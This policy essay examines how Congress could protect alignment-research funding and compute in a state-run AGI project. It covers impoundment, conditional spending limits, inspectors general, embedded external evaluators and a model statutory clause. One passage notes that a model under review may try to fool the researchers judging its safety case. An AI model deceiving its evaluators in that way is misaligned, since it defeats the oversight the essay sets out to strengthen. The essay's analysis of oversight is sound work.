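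Committing money early protects it from being rescinded or expiring. If the agency in the example had awarded $180 million by May, the president could have proposed rescinding only $20 million in August, apart from whatever the agency recovered by terminating grants. Contracts are somewhat safer than grants, because although the government can usually end a contract when it likes, it has to pay the contractor's costs so far and often the cost of winding up. But awarding money early means the agency has to choose projects before the year's most important models exist.

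Naming an amount for a program gives it only limited protection from a president who doesn't want to spend it. In the disputed year, Congress had provided $57.5 million specifically for housing counseling, and the president proposed cancelling $56.1 million of it. A separate account keeps the project's director from diverting alignment money, but OMB can still withhold the whole account with one letter.

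Permanent funding is also at risk if an official has to request it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations, but Vought, who is also the bureau's acting director, refused to request any money. On September 25, 2026, a court in Oregon held that his refusal violated the separation of powers, becoming the third court to reject the legal theory behind it, according to The Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). A permanent alignment fund should therefore receive its money automatically.

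Congress could also close the gap at the end of the year. Senators Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley tried to pass a bill that would have cancelled the 2026 pocket rescission and banned rescission requests within 90 days of expiry, but Senator Ron Johnson blocked it. Under that ban, the deadline for requests to rescind one-year money would be around July 2, leaving the agency about six weeks to spend it after the 45-day hold. Representative Brendan Boyle's bill would instead require OMB to release all money at least 90 days before it expires. This would help a program that has its proposals ready, though an agency whose leaders oppose the program could still let the 90 days pass without spending the money.

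All of these protections depend on someone noticing that the money has stopped. The museum agency ignored GAO's questions, but GAO could still reach a decision because it had public spending data, sworn testimony and the agency's website. OMB took its apportionments offline in March 2025 and restored them only after courts ordered it to. If a secret AGI project's apportionments were classified, the universities and contractors waiting for alignment money might not learn about a hold until October.

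## Which safeguards would suit a state-run AGI project?

Alignment research would be harder to protect in a state-run AGI project than in a company, because the work would be secret and the president might want to finish it before a rival does. Anyone checking how the reserve is used would need both a security clearance and enough knowledge of AI to tell an alignment experiment from product work. Few people have both, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, thinks the project might draft many or even most of the AI companies' employees, which would leave fewer to check it.

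The project would also have one main customer, the government, which affects where the computing power reserved for safety would come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. This company can move chips from serving customers to safety research without delaying its capabilities research. A state project with few customers would have to take nearly all the extra chips from capabilities research.

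Reserving more computing power for safety might cause only a fairly short delay. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, and total computing power doubles every six months. If a project with no customers would finish in 18 months with 5% of its computing power reserved for safety, raising that share to 20% would delay it by about one month, and raising it to one-third would delay it by about two. Nobody has tested this model on a real AGI project, and a director who believes a rival is three weeks behind would object even to a one-month delay.

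Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could set a single list of danger thresholds at which work must stop, without competition between companies undermining them. A foreign rival could still ignore the list.

### What the published plans say about money

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a US project, including emergency pauses, specialized auditors and a board with legal power over training. She wants a separate team for each line of safety research the project pursues, but none of the seven features is a reserved share of money or chips.

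Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a multinational project in more financial detail, though its author calls the note work in progress. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite organization that Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models. New members could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs.

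The plan reserves equity for outside countries but no money for alignment research. The safety budget isn't on its list of major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could set it alone. A reserved share for alignment research would be safer in the project's scaling policy, which does need a two-thirds vote. The staged sales could also help if the project could sell each new stage only after an auditor confirmed that alignment researchers had received their share of the last one.

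The closest proposal to a reserved share of computing power is meant for private companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require them to use a certain percentage of their computing power for outside customers and another for safety research, ideally research that outsiders can see. A secret state-run project couldn't show its safety research to outsiders.

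### Holding back part of the training money

The most promising safeguard is a conditional limit, which bars a project from committing part of its training money until an official certifies that the alignment team has received its share. This gives the director a reason to want the team paid, whereas a guaranteed minimum budget only forbids the director from taking the team's money.

Congress often puts such limits in defense laws. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, for example, held back a quarter of the travel money for the defense secretary's office until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

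If the law holds back a quarter of an AGI project's training money for a fiscal year that starts in October, and the project spends evenly, the limit has no effect until July. Releasing each quarter's money separately would make the limit take effect sooner. A limit on money also weakens once the project owns its chips, because it can then keep training by paying only for electricity and salaries. The limit should therefore cover accelerator-hours too.

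The drawback is that a dispute over paperwork could hold up a multibillion-dollar training run. Congress often deals with this risk by letting officials waive the conditions it sets, and officials do use that power. In September 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken waived human-rights conditions on $225 million of military aid to Egypt, which then received the full $1.3 billion.

A president may also ignore the limit. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier, although a spending law barred the Pentagon from paying for such transfers without giving Congress 30 days' notice. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but the Justice Department prosecuted no one. A president who thought AGI was a few weeks away might well take the same risk.

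### A separate recipient

Congress could give the alignment money to an organization that doesn't report to the project's director. Congress created a testing office like this at the Pentagon in 1983 to separate the people who judge whether a weapon works from the people developing it. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, so a separate alignment organization would need a minimum staff set by law as well as its own funding account.

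An alignment team separate from the main team would need its own machines for everyday experiments and a quota of hours on the main cluster for large ones. The biggest drawback of separation is that alignment researchers may hear about a new model late and get access to it even later.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board could appoint the organization's head. She bases the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate confirmation and expertise in nuclear safety. The Energy Department must give that board access to its facilities and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI board binding power. The president might still be able to dismiss its members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies that Congress had meant to be independent, while lawsuits over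 the removals continued.

### Funding for several years

Congress gives the Navy five years to commit its shipbuilding money, and it funds veterans' medical care a year ahead so that a late budget doesn't disrupt the hospitals. Congress could similarly provide four years of funding for alignment research in the law that starts an AGI project.

Funding for safety research is probably worth more if it comes early. In Gan's model, what safety researchers learn early lowers the risk of everything that comes later. But Congress would pay before anybody knew which research was useful, and committees would lose their yearly chance to correct mistakes.

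Advance funding doesn't bind a later Congress. Lawmakers used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025 they cancelled $1.1 billion it was due to receive over the next two fiscal years.

### Who could check the hours

The project would need an auditor with a security clearance, technical staff and access to every cluster. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Inspectors general can demand records and hear from whistleblowers. Their reports to Congress can become public after officials remove classified information, so the public could learn what percentage of computing power the alignment team gets without learning the size of the cluster.

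Presidents can dismiss inspectors general too, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night in January 2025. The financial records may also be poor. The Pentagon failed every department-wide audit from 2018 to 2025. Scheduler logs are easier to check because the computers produce them automatically.

A state-run project could also use outside assessors. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models from inside the company. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

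None of the four has the task of checking how OpenAI divides its computing power. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, observes that none is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says it will share materials including model checkpoints, source code and training data, but it doesn't list scheduler logs or accounts.

The four could probably check a compute share under different terms. Someone who can already read the source code and talk to engineers would also need only the scheduler logs and a full list of clusters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

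Apollo Research's current terms with OpenAI would make it hard to expose product work relabelled as alignment research. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But the best evidence of relabelling might be an engineer's statement that the product team had wanted a supposed alignment run all along.

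Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists further restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which in a secret state project could be every model. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

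Under one of its terms, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A similar term would be worth adopting for a state-run project, where an assessor with security clearance could tell the public that the project had withheld records, without describing them.

The assessors would also have to stay longer than in current pilots. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A compute share needs checking every quarter, because managers who know when the assessors will leave can wait until then to take the alignment team's chips for the main training run.

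Counting computing hours should still be easier than most of what these organizations do. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". An auditor can add up hours with ordinary software and check a sample of the jobs by hand.

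### Binding the companies that do the work

Forethought expects its multinational project to hire one or more AI companies, and a US project might do the same. The companies would then control most of the accelerator-hours, so a floor that applied only to the government's own spending would not cover those hours.

The government could write the share of computing power reserved for alignment research into its contracts with companies. Federal law already requires companies with large contracts to set percentage goals for the work they subcontract to small businesses. A company that misses a goal owes damages only if the government finds that it didn't make a good-faith effort, which is a weak test. A contract term for alignment research should instead reduce the company's fee automatically if it reserves less computing power than required.

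Defense auditors also make unannounced visits to contractors' workplaces to see whether employees are doing the work they bill for. An auditor of a state-run AGI project could similarly choose a random hour and ask what each alignment job running at the time was for.

A company could try to count safety research on its commercial chatbot toward the government's share, so the contract should count only research that serves the project's models. Companies would charge for meeting these requirements, and some might refuse. The project's contracting officer could also quietly drop the requirement to keep an important supplier, which is a reason to put it in the law.

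### A model clause

A short clause could combine these safeguards:

> (a) The Treasury shall deposit in the Alignment Research Account at least 20 percent of all money that Congress provides to the AGI Project in any Act or classified annex, except money for computing hardware. Each deposit shall remain available for four years. The Alignment Director, who does not report to the Project Director, shall obligate at least three quarters of each deposit within nine months. No official may transfer or reprogram money out of the Account. (b) In each quarter, alignment research shall receive at least 20 percent of the accelerator-hours that the Project and its contractors use, adjusted for chip performance and with the same priority as training. (c) After the first quarter, the Project may use no more than half of its training funds and training hours in any quarter until the Special Inspector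 General certifies that the Project met (a) and (b) in the previous quarter and that no official is withholding money from the Account. (d) "Alignment research" means research on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and overseers intend. It excludes security, product testing, routine monitoring, and any training run that the Project would have carried out anyway. (e) Every contract for the Project shall apply (b) and (d) to the contractor's work for the Project and require the contractor to give the Special Inspector General its scheduler records and code. (f) The Special Inspector General shall publish the percentages each quarter.

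In the imaginary $10 billion program, this comes to $600 million in cash and a fifth of the machine time. If the inspector general refused to certify, training could continue on half the chips. Under Gan's square-root assumption, this would slow research by about 30%. That would be enough to concern a director, but it would give a president less reason to demand a waiver than a complete halt in training would.

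An executive official has to make the decision in (c). After the Chadha ruling, a committee of Congress can't hold a veto. Giving the decision to GAO would probably fail too. The Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that Congress can't give executive powers to GAO's head, the comptroller general, because Congress can remove that official.

### Testing the clause against four threats

This clause would make relabelling harder but still possible. An inspector general who reads a sample of code would catch ordinary product work relabelled as safety research, but would still have to judge the runs that serve both safety and the product. Gan finds that fixing a safety share in advance has little downside unless the safety work also makes models more capable, and considers the two kinds of research hard to tell apart. The director could also shrink the cash reserve by classifying other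 expenses as hardware.

The clause prevents the funds from being reprogrammed or transferred, as far as a law can. The money is in a separate account, controlled by someone who doesn't report to the project's director, and (a) forbids moving it. The Alignment Director can also refuse excessive overhead charges.

The clause relies mainly on the president's self-interest to prevent impoundment. A president who withheld the alignment money would lose half of the project's training capacity the next quarter. Funds available for four years would also be safe from a pocket rescission until their last year. But the penalty works only while an honest inspector general is in office. A president could install a loyal one who certifies anything, or order the training to continue without a certificate, and a court might not rule until the project was over.

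A later Congress could repeal the clause with one sentence in a spending bill, and no wording in the original law can prevent that. The published percentages might make repeal more embarrassing, and the government would still owe money on contracts it had already signed.

### Paying for effort or requiring a result

A project could obey the clause perfectly and still build dangerous models, because the reserved share only measures effort, and the research might teach nothing. Gan shows that moving chips from the main research to safety research could even raise the risk in that case, because the main research would slow down and the project would spend longer operating models at each dangerous level. In Gan's main scenario, moving additional computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but that result depends on assumptions about how dangerous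 AI is and how productive safety research is.

Critics of reserving a share of resources for alignment research would therefore rather set conditions on the result or give people the power to stop the work. The table compares these two safeguards with a percentage share and a minimum dollar amount.

| Condition | What somebody must check in secret | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money and hours | Accounts, logs and a sample of code | Researchers use the share but learn little |
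| Dollar floor | Accounts | It becomes trivial as the project grows |
| Safety result before the next stage | Whether the evidence shows that the model is safe | Leaders accept weak evidence |
| Right to pause | Whether training stopped when someone asked | Staff are afraid to use it, or leaders overrule them |

The dollar floor is the easiest to check, but it doesn't guarantee any chips.

Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to make the project show that each step is safe. The technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe) before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. She concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will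 probably be necessary.

A president in a race would be under great pressure to lower the standard instead. Defense law has a milder version of this rule. A major weapon can't go into full production until the Pentagon has finished realistic testing and Congress has the report, but the weapon doesn't have to pass. Even so, Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters at the "low" rate when the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. An AGI project could similarly get around the rule by calling its largest training run preliminary.

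Supporters of a share can reply that in a secret project, effort is much easier to verify than safety. An inspector with a few technical staff can count hours, whereas judging a safety case takes some of the best alignment researchers in the country, and the model may be trying to fool them. A share would also help whistleblowers. Federal law protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI risks may be too uncertain for them to prove one. An employee who reports that the project broke a spending law doesn't have to prove any danger.

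A right to pause deals with emergencies that neither a reserved share of resources nor a scheduled safety case would address. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this, and suggests an alternative in which staff could only request a pause. The right takes few resources until somebody uses it, but it doesn't fund any research.

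Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause the most advanced AI development across the industry until a new federal department had set safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

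A pause could also increase the alignment share. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that policy encourage developers to move resources from risky work to making that work safer, or to spreading the benefits of AI, when automated AI research crosses a defined risk threshold. A state project could apply this by giving the alignment team the chips that a paused training run leaves idle.

If the board can actually refuse the president, requiring a safety result protects the public better than reserving a share of funds and computing power for alignment research. The project would still need that reserve, though. Without enough alignment research, the board would have to keep choosing between accepting weak evidence and extending the pause, and in a race it would probably accept the weak evidence.
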